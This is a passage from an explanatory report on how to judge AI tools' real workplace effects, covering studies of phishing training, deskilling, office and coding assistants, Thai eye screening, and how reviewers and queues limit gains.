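Research on phishing training produced the opposite surprise, as early results were promising but the effect at work was weak. In embedded training, an organisation sends its staff fake phishing emails, and anyone who clicks the link sees a short lesson. In laboratory experiments in 2007, Ponnurangam Kumaraguru and colleagues found that people recognised phishing better after such lessons. Their 2009 study of 515 volunteers at Carnegie Mellon University, who used their normal email, found that the benefit lasted at least 28 days.

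In a randomised trial reported in 2025, Grant Ho and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to about 19,500 UC San Diego Health employees over eight months. Trained employees fell for the emails less often than untrained ones, but by less than 2 percentage points. Employees who had recently completed the annual security course did no better than those who had taken it longer ago.

The weaker result is most likely due to the realistic setting. A laboratory participant reads the lesson because the experimenter set aside time for it, whereas a hospital employee who has clicked on a bad link wants to get back to work. Employees at UC San Diego Health usually spent less than a minute on the training page. Those who never clicked saw no lesson, which also diluted the average effect. Lesson design probably matters less, because the trial included several kinds and the gains were small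 across them. Employees who completed an interactive lesson were less likely to click later, but careful people may also be more likely to finish a lesson.

It is harder to say what habituation contributed, because the Carnegie Mellon and San Diego studies differed in their participants and emails as well as in length. The Carnegie Mellon result shows that volunteers can retain a lesson for a month. The San Diego result is still a reason for caution if an office plans to prevent over-reliance on AI by showing handlers a lesson each time they accept a wrong answer. Handlers might read every lesson in a half-hour experiment but stop reading them with repeated use.

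### What people can do after the tool is gone

Measuring the skilling effect requires testing people without the AI. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues ran such a test in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers* with consultants at Boston Consulting Group, most of whom had no coding experience. Each consultant attempted two of three 90-minute data-science tasks. One group had ChatGPT and a 20-minute lesson in using it, and the other had a lesson on the public websites that data scientists normally consult. Of the 986 consultants, 487 submitted work.

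Participants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher on coding, 20 higher on statistics and 17 higher on prediction. Everyone then answered technical questions on similar topics without ChatGPT, and Wiles and colleagues found no evidence that the ChatGPT group did better. That group was also worse at guessing which problems ChatGPT could solve, a skill that people need when deciding whether to trust its answers.

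The immediate effect was therefore large, but the skilling effect was too small to detect. The consultants had used ChatGPT on the tasks for at most three hours, which is very little time to learn data science or forget existing skills. The result is a good reason not to treat AI-assisted work as proof that somebody has acquired a skill, but it is much weaker evidence about how a year of assisted work would affect skills.

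Even brief use of AI can improve people's skills, depending on how they use it. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* describes an experiment in which law students who used AI early in an exercise did better later, after losing access to it. According to Midwest Frontier AI, about 100 students took part, and the comparison group could use AI only for final editing.

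Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* (2026) summarises a longer trial, which followed practising patent lawyers for three months. David Autor, an economist at MIT, and six Google researchers randomly chose 90 of 133 lawyers at 11 US firms to receive an AI drafting assistant for their daily work. The lawyers drafted patents for simulated inventions soon after the start and again about three months later, and then corrected a faulty draft without AI. Attorneys from another firm graded the work without knowing who had used the assistant.

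| Task | Who could use AI | Advantage of the AI group, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting, planned for day 10 | The AI group | 0.34 |
| Drafting, planned for day 90 | The AI group | 0.38 |
| Correcting a draft, planned for day 90 | Nobody | 0.32 |

The figure for correcting a draft, which comes from the newsletter The Signal, combines lawyers whose results differed by experience. Those with at least seven years' experience gained 0.45 standard deviations. Junior lawyers gained nothing on average, and their scores spread towards both ends, although they had improved more than senior lawyers when drafting with AI. Autor told Fortune that AI was "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*).

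The groups of junior lawyers are too small to support much confidence in that conclusion. According to Park (2026) in *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, a Korean summary of the trial, only 24 junior lawyers corrected the draft, 7 of them in the group without AI. If scores vary equally in both groups, the difference between their average scores has a 95% margin of error of about 0.9 standard deviations, so the trial could easily have missed a gain as large as the senior lawyers'. The same rough calculation gives a margin of about 0.5 for the senior lawyers, though adjusting for differences between firms may narrow it.

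The similar drafting results at the two dates suggest that the benefit of the assistant did not wear off quickly. They don't rule out habituation, because the later task was harder and Google updated the assistant during the trial. No lawyer first used the assistant at three months, so its effect on a new user at that point is unknown. Google also paid for the trial, and all 11 firms draft patents for Google.

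*AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), the preregistered plan, describes the drafting tests as laboratory experiments. They ran alongside daily use of the tool at work. An employer could do the same by letting staff use a tool for months and testing them on standard cases at intervals, which is cheaper than grading everything they do.

Workplace records suggest that the skilling effect can be positive or negative. At the call centre that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, agents were more productive during outages of the AI assistant than they had been before they got it, which suggests that they had learned from its replies. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported the opposite among doctors who look for growths in the bowel at four Polish centres. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4%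 of the examinations they did without AI afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the fall.

The call-centre tool showed agents good answers that they could read and remember, while the bowel-screening tool pointed out suspicious spots and may have left doctors less practised at searching on their own. If that explains the difference, a claims office should worry more about a tool that only flags suspicious claims than about one that explains what is suspicious about them.

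### What to take from a short study, and what to ask for

A one-session experiment can estimate a tool's immediate effect on new users. It can also show which of two screens is easier to understand at first, or which kinds of wrong answer people accept. If the benefit depends on practice or continued attention, the office has to allow for habituation separately. After adjusting for experience, the office forecast a gain of 3 points. If managers think habituation could change this by anything from −4 to +2 points, the global effect lies between −1 and 5 points, before allowing for sampling error.

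The right length of study depends on the job. Three months is a sensible minimum for a tool that staff will use daily, with measurements in the first days, after two weeks and at the end. The study should last longer if audits take longer than that, because handlers can't learn from mistakes that nobody has found. Uptake can also be slow. MIT Sloan reports that average adoption was only about 60% after a year at three companies that introduced an AI coding assistant. The effect of offering a tool may therefore keep changing after its regular users have settled into a routine.

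The office should ask the researchers or the vendor for:

- the order in which each person handled cases, with the advice, the decision and the eventual outcome for each;
- the date when each person got access, and how often they used the tool afterwards;
- results over the same months for people who never had access, to separate habituation from other changes;
- the dates of any updates to the tool or changes in the mix of cases;
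- scores on comparable cases without AI at the start and end, for people with and without access.

The office can use its case records to calculate how often people followed right and wrong advice each week. If they follow both more often over time, they are probably becoming over-reliant. If they follow both less often, they are tiring of the advice. If they follow right advice more often and wrong advice less often, they are learning when to trust the tool, and a one-session result may understate its value.

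## Allowing for the organisation around the task

A claims office could correctly predict how its handlers will use AI advice months from now and still be wrong about what the insurer gains. Handlers spend only part of the week making decisions, and other people have to approve, pay or defend what they decide. A real gain on the task can therefore lead to a smaller benefit, or none, for customers or the insurer's accounts.

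### From one task to a working week

As in the earlier example of coverage decisions, the saving for the whole job is the task's share of the week multiplied by the share of the task's time that AI saves. A 40% saving on work that fills 10% of the week saves 4% of the week, or 96 minutes out of 40 hours. Even a tool that did the task instantly would save only 10% of the week. Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law, which implies that speeding up one part of a program can't save more time than that part took.

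The 96 minutes are a starting point. With invented figures for the rest, the calculation might continue like this:

| | Minutes a week |
|---|---|
| Saving predicted from the experiment | 96 |
| Staff use the tool for only three-quarters of the work | −24 |
| Checking that the experiment did not require | −20 |
| New tasks, such as reporting the tool's mistakes | −12 |
| Time left for other work | 40 |

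The saving is now 1.7% of the week. The office should subtract checking time only if the experimenters left it out. If they timed people until they had a finished and checked answer, the 40% already accounts for checking.

Waiting time needs to be calculated separately because it delays the work without using anybody's time. If a letter takes a handler two hours and then waits five days for approval, halving the handler's time gets it to the customer one hour sooner.

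### Writing and office work, from the task to the payroll

In 2023, the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang published one of the first randomised experiments on ChatGPT. They gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks typical of their occupations, such as press releases, brief reports and delicate emails. Access to ChatGPT cut the average time by 40%, and experienced professionals rated the work 18% higher. Noy and Zhang cautioned that the tasks were self-contained and needed little knowledge of a particular firm, which may have inflated the effect. The experiment also left out steps that can follow the writing in a workplace, such as getting a press release approved by the legal department.

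Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) found in *AI and jobs* that more than 70% of experiments on generative AI used simple, well-defined tasks. Productivity gains were roughly 20% to 60% in controlled trials and 15% to 30% in field experiments. The two groups of studies covered different tasks and tools, so we can't use the gap to decide how much to discount laboratory results.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, which measured how 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms spent their time over six months. A random half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds AI to Microsoft's email, document and meeting software. On average, workers with access spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, about 3% of a 40-hour week. For those who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks because they had been given access, the estimated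 saving was 3.6 hours a week, or 31% of the time they had previously spent on email.

The 1.3-hour figure is an average over everybody who received a licence, so it is the better guide for an employer who pays for all the licences. The 3.6-hour figure is 1.3 hours divided by the increase in the share of regular users, which works out from the two figures as about 36 percentage points. This calculation attributes the whole effect to regular users, so 3.6 hours is too high if occasional users also saved time.

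Time in meetings did not change significantly. An earlier report on the trial, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), found as many firms where meeting time fell significantly as firms where it rose. Workers with Copilot replied to as many email conversations as their colleagues, so they had not saved time by ignoring messages. But the researchers couldn't see the content of the work, so they couldn't tell whether it improved.

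A newer study, *Adoption of Generative AI in the Workplace* (Counts, 2026), counts actions in the same family of programs at several multinational companies. Among people who used the AI system more than 100 times in the 20 weeks after adopting it, adoption was associated with a 21.2% rise in productivity actions, such as creating content in Word, and a 7.1% rise in communication actions. The study compared changes over time between groups but did not randomise who became a heavy user. People who start a big project may both write more and use AI more. Actions are also a poor measure of output, since rewriting a bad AI draft can take as many actions as writing a good draft.

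*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark to official records of their pay and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations in which chatbots should be especially useful, including accounting, teaching and software development. In the 2025 version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average. The records showed no detectable effect on pay or hours. The 2025 version ruled out average effects larger than 1%, and the 2026 version, which follows workers to December 2024, ruled out effects larger than 2%.

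Simply comparing the pay of users and non-users would have given a different answer, because chatbot users whose employers encouraged their use earned about 9% more than non-users whose employers did not. That gap already existed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so Humlum and Vestergaard compared how pay changed in each group after that date. They did find one difference in the records, that chatbot users had moved into new occupations more often, so the method could detect a change of that kind.

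| Study | What it measured | Result | What makes the result causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | Time on short writing tasks | 40% less | Random assignment |
| Dillon and colleagues | Hours a week on email | 1.3 fewer with access | Random assignment |
| Counts | Actions in office software | 21.2% more for productivity, 7.1% more for communication | Only the assumption that heavy users would otherwise have changed as the comparison group did |
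| Humlum and Vestergaard, survey | Users' own estimates of time saved | About 3% | Nothing, because users had to guess how long the work would have taken without AI |
| Humlum and Vestergaard, payroll | Pay and recorded hours | No detectable effect | Only the assumption that users and non-users would otherwise have had similar changes |

These results can all be true. A 40% saving on some tasks amounts to 3% of the week if those tasks fill 7.5% of it (0.075 × 0.4 = 0.03). Nobody measured that share in Denmark, so the calculation shows only that the two figures are compatible. People who use the saved time to write another document will take more actions but work the same number of hours. Their pay may also stay the same, because employers don't automatically pass on the benefit.

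Humlum and Vestergaard had company accounts only up to 2022, so they could not test whether sales or output per worker rose. Their Danish result therefore doesn't prove that chatbots left output unchanged. An insurer that wants more claims settled for the same wages needs to measure how many claims its staff settle.

More recent self-reports suggest that AI saves some workers far more time than others, which an average doesn't show. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026. Most workers (55%) did not use AI regularly, while the 9% who said it saved them at least eight hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. Averaged over the whole workforce, the savings of that 9% alone are at least 0.09 × 8 = 0.72 hours per worker, or 1.8% of a 40-hour week. A firm that asks its keenest users how much time AI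 saves would get a figure that applies to few of their colleagues.

American research on pay also differs from the Danish study in its results. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) reports higher earnings in occupations more exposed to language models, with little or no effect on unemployment. It compared occupations by how much AI could affect their work, whereas the Danish study compared people who did and did not use chatbots. The choice of comparison can affect the result. In Denmark, the number of young workers also fell in exposed occupations, but the fall was no larger in workplaces that encouraged chatbots than in others.

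### Screening for eye disease in Thailand

A health service can run into the same problem with a system that is very accurate at its task. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can cause blindness if it isn't treated in time. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and about 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to an eye doctor elsewhere, and results could take up to ten weeks. Google developed a deep-learning system that could assess a photograph while the patient was still in the clinic.

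The system had done well on stored photographs. *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018) compared it with the graders in Thailand's national screening programme on about 25,000 images. The system detected 97% of the cases that needed referral, compared with 74% for the graders. Its specificity was 96%, compared with their 98%. The researchers excluded photographs that were too poor to grade. They also wrote that the effects on clinic workflow and patients mattered as much as accuracy and still needed study.

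For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics. Good eye photographs require a dark room so that the patient's pupils widen, but only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken. In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) as too poor to assess. Nurses found this frustrating when they could read a slightly blurred picture themselves.

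Under the study's rules, patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist at a hospital, even if their eyes were healthy. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients need referral and the system performs as it did on the stored photographs. It refers 97 of those 100 and 36 of the 900 healthy patients, so 73% of referrals are correct. Now suppose that it rejects the photographs of 21% of patients, sick and healthy alike, and the clinic refers them all. Referrals rise from 133 to about 315, and only 31% of the patients referred need it, even though the system is just as accurate as before on the photographs it accepts.

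Slow internet connections caused another delay. The system assessed images instantly, but it ran on remote computers, and uploading an image could take 60 to 90 seconds. At that rate, a clinic uploading one image per eye, one after another, would need 6.7 to 10 hours for 200 patients. At one clinic the connection failed for two hours, and staff screened only about 100 patients instead of the usual 200.

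Even a correct and immediate result could be unwelcome, because a referral might mean a long journey and another day off work. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because they thought the trip would cause needless hardship. In an accuracy test, a referral is correct if the eye is diseased, but the patient benefits only if they get to the hospital and are treated.

Google later changed the rule on rejected images, according to its *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. An eye specialist would review each one alongside the patient's medical records before anyone sent the patient to hospital. This should prevent many wasted journeys, but it gives some work back to the specialists the system was supposed to relieve. It also does nothing about bright rooms or slow connections.

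The system's accuracy did carry over to the clinics. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) tested it on patients in Thailand's screening programme. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases and specialists reviewing the same images detected 84.8%, with almost identical specificity. Of the 7,651 patients, 31.5% received a referral because of eye disease, unreadable images or poor eyesight. Recruitment began in late 2018 and overlapped with the fieldwork, so these results can't show how much the later change helped. Neither study compared the clinics with similar ones that lacked the system, so its effect on patients' sight is also unknown.

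### When one worker's output becomes another's queue

The Thai nurses and specialists depended on one another's work, as most employees do. Statisticians call it interference when one person's outcome depends on whether somebody else gets the treatment. The usual treatment effect, Y(1) − Y(0), assumes no interference. With interference, we have to write the outcome as Y(*x*, *p*), where *x* is whether the worker has the tool and *p* is the share of all workers who have it. A pilot measures Y(1, *p*) − Y(0, *p*) for some small *p*. The employer wants to know Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0), the difference between everybody having the tool and nobody having it.

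Suppose ten claims handlers each finish 20 claims a day, or 25 with AI. Supervisors must approve every claim. They take claims in the order they arrive and can approve 210 a day in total.

| Handlers with AI | Claims finished | Claims approved | Approved per handler with AI | Approved per handler without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | n/a | 20 |
| 2 | 210 | 210 | 25 | 20 |
| 5 | 225 | 210 | 23.3 | 18.7 |
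| 10 | 250 | 210 | 21 | n/a |

A pilot with two AI users shows a gain of 25%, which is correct for two users. A pilot with five also shows 25% (23.3 against 18.7), but this comparison is misleading because the AI users' claims are delaying those of their colleagues, and the office as a whole approves only 5% more than before. Giving everybody the tool doesn't raise that 5%, and the backlog grows by 40 claims a day. Programmers meet the same limit when AI writes code faster than their colleagues can check it, as *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes.

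Delays grow well before the supervisors reach their limit. If claims arrive at random and some take much longer than others, a standard queueing formula gives the average time until approval as 1/(μ − λ) hours, where μ is the number of claims a supervisor can approve in an hour and λ is the number that arrive. With a capacity of ten an hour, a 19% increase in arrivals, from 8 to 9.5 an hour, quadruples the average time from half an hour to two hours.

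Interference can also make a small pilot understate a tool's benefits. Meeting summaries may save little time while most of the team still expects everyone to attend. In the Copilot trial, the median worker had only one close colleague with access. Dillon and colleagues found larger changes in work that people could alter alone, such as email, than in work that required coordination. Workers with more close colleagues on Copilot behaved much the same, but even they were mostly at firms where few staff had licences. The trial therefore can't show what would happen if a whole firm reorganised its meetings around the tool.

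The Danish comparison of chatbot users with non-users has a related gap, because it would miss any effect that raised or lowered everybody's pay equally. The researchers looked for such effects in several ways, including checking whether pay and hours in the exposed occupations had moved differently from those in the rest of the economy, and found no sign of them. The survey did show some effects on non-users' work. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported new work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use of it.

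### A product workshop at Procter & Gamble

Some experiments have coworkers do the task together. In 2024, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a one-day product-development workshop with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, the consumer-goods company. Participants worked on real problems from their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Expert judges graded the proposals.

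| | Quality compared with people working alone without AI, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Pairs without AI | +0.24 |
| Individuals with AI | +0.37 |
| Pairs with AI | +0.39 |

Individuals with AI did at least as well on average as pairs without it, and they finished about 16% faster than individuals without it. Technical staff without AI tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, while people with AI produced more balanced proposals. Adding a second person barely improved average quality when AI was available, although pairs with AI were more likely to produce proposals in the top tenth.

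This exercise includes much that an online experiment leaves out. The participants knew the company and its products, the problems mattered to their employer, and the comparison included the help people would normally get from a colleague. An employer could reasonably use the result to decide how to run the first day of a project.

Using the result to halve the size of product teams would be riskier. The researchers formed the pairs for the workshop, so the partners had no established way of working together. The judges scored only the proposals, and nobody had to turn one into a product. That takes laboratory tests, legal checks, factory time and a budget, which determine how much of a proposal's quality reaches a shop. A colleague who helped write the proposal may later defend it in another department or notice that the factory can't make it. If the company can develop only five ideas a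 year, having twice as many good proposals won't double the number of launches, though it may improve the five that it chooses.

### Questions about the target workplace

Before applying a saving measured in an experiment to its own budget, the claims office should follow one claim from arrival to payment and note who handles it, for how long, and how long it waits in between. It should also find out who receives the handlers' output and how much more work those people could take on. If supervisors are already at their limit, the office should forecast the number of approvals rather than the number of decisions, and it may gain more from a tool that helps the supervisors.

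Someone also has to answer for mistakes. If a supervisor must reread every letter that AI helped to write, the office should value that time at the supervisor's wage. Suppose the tool saves a handler 12 minutes per letter but adds 8 minutes of checking by a supervisor who earns twice as much. The checking costs as much as 16 minutes of the handler's time, so the office loses money on every letter. Reviewing AI output is already a common part of new work in Denmark, where quality review, ethics and compliance made up 35% of the new AI-related tasks that workers described.

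Experimenters often tell participants to use AI or put its answer in front of them, whereas staff may be free to ignore it. In the Copilot trial, workers could choose, and those with access used it in 41% of weeks on average. Firm averages ranged from 6.3% to 75%, and a worker's firm predicted use better than their previous work habits or industry did. In Denmark, 41% of workers had tried chatbots at work where the employer did nothing to promote them, compared with 93% where the employer encouraged their use and provided both a company chatbot and training. Those employers may have differed in other ways, so encouragement alone might not produce the same increase. An office can still check what an experiment required of its participants and whether the office's own managers would require the same of staff.

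The value of the saved time depends on how people use it. In the Danish survey, 85% of chatbot users said they spent it on other tasks, about 30% spent more time on the same tasks and fewer than 10% took more breaks. Respondents could choose more than one answer. An extra half-hour is worth much more to an office if handlers use it to clear a backlog of complicated claims than if they write reports that nobody reads. AI use may also lengthen the working day. ActivTrak's *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users*, from a company that sells software for monitoring work, reports a correlation that could arise simply because busy people are more likely to use AI. The office could choose in advance what handlers should do with the saved time, such as phoning customers whose claims are late, and then measure whether they do more of it.

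## AI coding tools, from a set exercise to real repositories

Software development is one of the most closely studied kinds of AI-assisted work. Researchers have studied AI coding tools in a set exercise, field experiments and the public records of software projects. Developers with AI finished in less than half the time in one study and took almost a fifth longer in another.

Three studies show how far the results can differ. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) had freelancers write a small program. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed the results at three large companies where managers gave an AI assistant to randomly chosen developers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a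 later trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, with developers working on their own projects.

The companies counted pull requests, which are sets of code changes that developers submit for colleagues to review and add to the shared code.

| | Copilot exercise | Three companies | METR, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95 freelancers from Upwork | 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer | 16 experienced open-source developers |
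| Task | Write a small web server from a fixed description | Their normal work | 246 tasks from their own projects |
| Tool | GitHub Copilot in 2022, which suggested code as people typed | GitHub Copilot in 2022 and 2023 | Mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet |
| Outcome | Minutes until the program passed 12 tests | Pull requests per week | Hours spent on each task, including changes after review |
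| Result with AI | 55.8% less time | 26% more | 19% more time |
| 95% interval | 21% to 89% less | 6% to 46% more | 2% to 39% more |

### The web-server exercise

The freelancers had to write a program that reads the text of a request for a web page and returns the right reply. It didn't have to handle network traffic. They could see the tests it had to pass, and they earned $160 if they finished within 30 minutes but $20 if they took more than 150 minutes.

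People with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, and people without it took 161. These averages leave out the 25 people who didn't finish, 10 with Copilot and 15 without. If the people who gave up were the slowest, the real time saved may have been larger.

At work, code usually has to do more than pass someone else's tests, because colleagues must be able to understand and change it years later. Peng and colleagues did not measure code quality, and they noted that their standardised task differed from collaboration on large projects.

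Adjusting the result for experience would not have led an employer to expect that METR's developers, who typically had more than a decade of experience, might slow down. Each extra year of experience reduced the time saved by about 8.2 minutes, although this estimate narrowly missed statistical significance. The average participant had six years' experience and saved 90 minutes, so a linear extrapolation to ten years' experience gives 90 − 4 × 8.2 ≈ 57 minutes saved.

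### Normal work at three companies

The company result looks much smaller than the freelancers' result, partly because the two measure different things. Someone who needs 55.8% less time for each task can finish 1 / 0.442 ≈ 2.26 times as many, an increase of 126%, while the companies' developers completed 26% more. The two figures would agree if the freelancers' saving applied to 37% of a developer's week, but nobody measured that share.

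The 26% is the estimated effect on developers who used Copilot because their employer offered it. Roughly 30% to 40% of the developers never tried it, so a manager who offers the tool to everyone can expect a smaller average gain, at least at first.

Each company's experiment gave an imprecise estimate. The estimated increase was 27% at Microsoft, with an interval of 2% to 53%. It was 18% at Accenture and 54% at the third company, with intervals that both included a loss. Accenture also abandoned another trial after a layoff that affected 42% of the participants. That trial's estimate was a fall of 39%, with a standard error of 37 points, and including it lowers the combined gain from 26% to 21%. Cui and colleagues therefore provide reasonable evidence that Copilot helped, but an employer couldn't use their result to choose between forecasts of 10% and 40%.

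Another weakness of counting pull requests, according to Becker and colleagues, is that developers with AI might split the same work into more pieces, which would raise the count without raising productivity.

### METR's early-2025 trial

METR's trial avoided that problem by setting the tasks in advance. The developers listed real tasks from their projects, such as bug fixes, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. It paid the developers $150 an hour.

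The developers expected AI to reduce their time on tasks by 24%, but it increased it by 19%. After the study, they still believed that AI had saved them 20%. Outside experts had also predicted savings, of 39% among economists and 38% among machine learning specialists. The freelancers in the Copilot exercise instead underestimated the benefit, guessing that the tool raised productivity by 35%, well below the measured gain.

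Screen recordings show that when developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent a larger share writing instructions for the AI, waiting for its output, reviewing that output and doing nothing visible on screen.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five:

- the developers were too optimistic about how much AI would help;
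- they already knew the code well, after an average of five years on the project;
- the projects were large and complex, with over a million lines of code on average;
- the AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions;
- the AI didn't use unwritten knowledge about how the project worked.

The trial was too small to test these explanations separately. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to all programming, because AI could still save a lot of time on new projects or unfamiliar code.

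### The tasks that developers held back

METR started another trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, who completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February but considers them an unreliable guide to how much AI was helping by then.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the early-2025 trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of them who returned in late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
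| 47 new recruits in late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both late-2025 intervals include zero, so neither group's result rules out AI having made no difference. The change since the first trial is clearer. Dividing the returning developers' 0.82 by the earlier 1.19 gives 0.69. If the two estimates are independent, the 95% interval for that ratio is roughly 0.50 to 0.95, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Better tools are an obvious possible explanation, but six of the original developers did not return, and the tasks and the pay had also changed.

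METR's main concern is missing data. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

A small example shows how this biases the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 120 minutes without AI. AI saves a little time on six and a lot on the other four. The developer submits all six tasks where AI saves a little time, but only one of the four where it saves a lot.

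| | Tasks | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 6 | 720 | 684 | 5% |
| Tasks that suit AI | 4 | 480 | 192 | 60% |
| All the developer's work | 10 | 1,200 | 876 | 27% |
| Tasks submitted to the study | 7 | 840 | 732 | 13% |

Even if the researchers randomise the seven submitted tasks perfectly, they can still find less than half of the true saving. If the developer held back all four tasks that suit AI, overlap would fail and reweighting could not recover the 27%, because the sample would have no such tasks to reweight.

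The bias runs in this direction only if developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up. METR's first trial gives some reason to doubt that they can, but the later data suggest that they have some idea. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) found that AI saved 12% of the time on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI would have been unusually helpful for them, which raised the overall saving from 6% to about 20%. TFD chose those assumptions to favour a high figure and gave no margin of error, so the 20% only illustrates how much selection could matter.

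Other problems probably also hid some of the benefit. METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may have put off people who disliked working without AI. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and one finished none. If these were the longer tasks, the average time without AI would be too low. Developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble reporting how long each task took, because they worked on something else while they waited.

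### Telling the causes apart

The Copilot exercise and METR's first trial differ in the developers, the code, the task, the tool and the outcome, so comparing their headline results can't show which of these differences turned a time saving into a slowdown. Testing each possible cause requires a comparison that keeps the others the same.

| Possible cause | Comparison that would isolate it | Closest existing evidence |
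|---|---|---|
| Developer | People with different experience doing the same tasks with the same tool | Less experienced developers gained more in the Copilot exercise and at Microsoft |
| Codebase | The same people working on familiar and unfamiliar code | METR's first group slowed down more on work they knew better |
| Task | METR's developers doing the web-server exercise | None of these studies |
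| Tool version | The same people doing similar tasks with old and new versions | METR's returning developers |
| Outcome | Time, pull requests and finished software recorded for the same people | Records from GitHub, a website where developers store and share code |

The web-server exercise would take METR's developers an hour or two each. If they also finished it much faster with the 2022 version of Copilot than without it, their experience could not be the main reason they were slower with AI on their own projects.

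The late-2025 trial weakly tests whether large, old codebases caused the slowdown. If they did, AI should have saved the new recruits more time than the returning developers, because the new recruits' projects included smaller and newer ones. Their estimated saving was smaller, but the intervals overlap too much to rule out the explanation.

### When the tool improves after the study

Between 2022 and 2026, AI coding tools changed from programs that suggest the next few lines of code to agents that carry out whole tasks. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through these changes. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

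The main measure was commits, the small batches of changes that developers save as they work. Autocomplete raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the cumulative increase to about 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

The effect also changed within a single product. Among people who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, within three weeks of its release, the increase in commits declined and levelled off in mid-2025, then rose sharply when the new model Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November. Autocomplete users in 2022, whose tool's underlying model had not changed, showed no such rise. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models, rather than practice, explain most of the later growth.

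Nobody randomised who adopted these tools, and developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. To check this, the researchers looked at developers who adopted Docker, a programming tool without AI. Those developers' commits settled at about 23% above their earlier level. Some of the increase attributed to AI may therefore reflect busier developers, but probably not most of it.

An early-2025 trial is therefore a poor guide to agents in late 2026. METR's first participants mostly worked on one task at a time with models that often needed correction, which is a different treatment from giving four tasks to four agents and reviewing the results. The finding that developers misjudged their own speed may hold up longer because it depends less on the tool, but it also needs checking with current agents.

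### More code, but not as many releases

Demirer and colleagues also followed the work from lines of code to releases, which are the packaged versions of software that people can install.

| Increase after adoption | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

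For all three generations of tools together, commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. The increase in releases was 29% for Claude Code users and close to zero for users of GitHub's agent and OpenAI's Codex.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human work, such as reviewing code. Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by *A*, while the human work at the next stage stays the same. The next stage's output is then multiplied by

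[θ*A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

θ measures how strongly the next stage depends on the previous one, and σ measures how easily more code can replace human work. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3. If θ is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by at most 26%, because people would still have to review and assemble the code.

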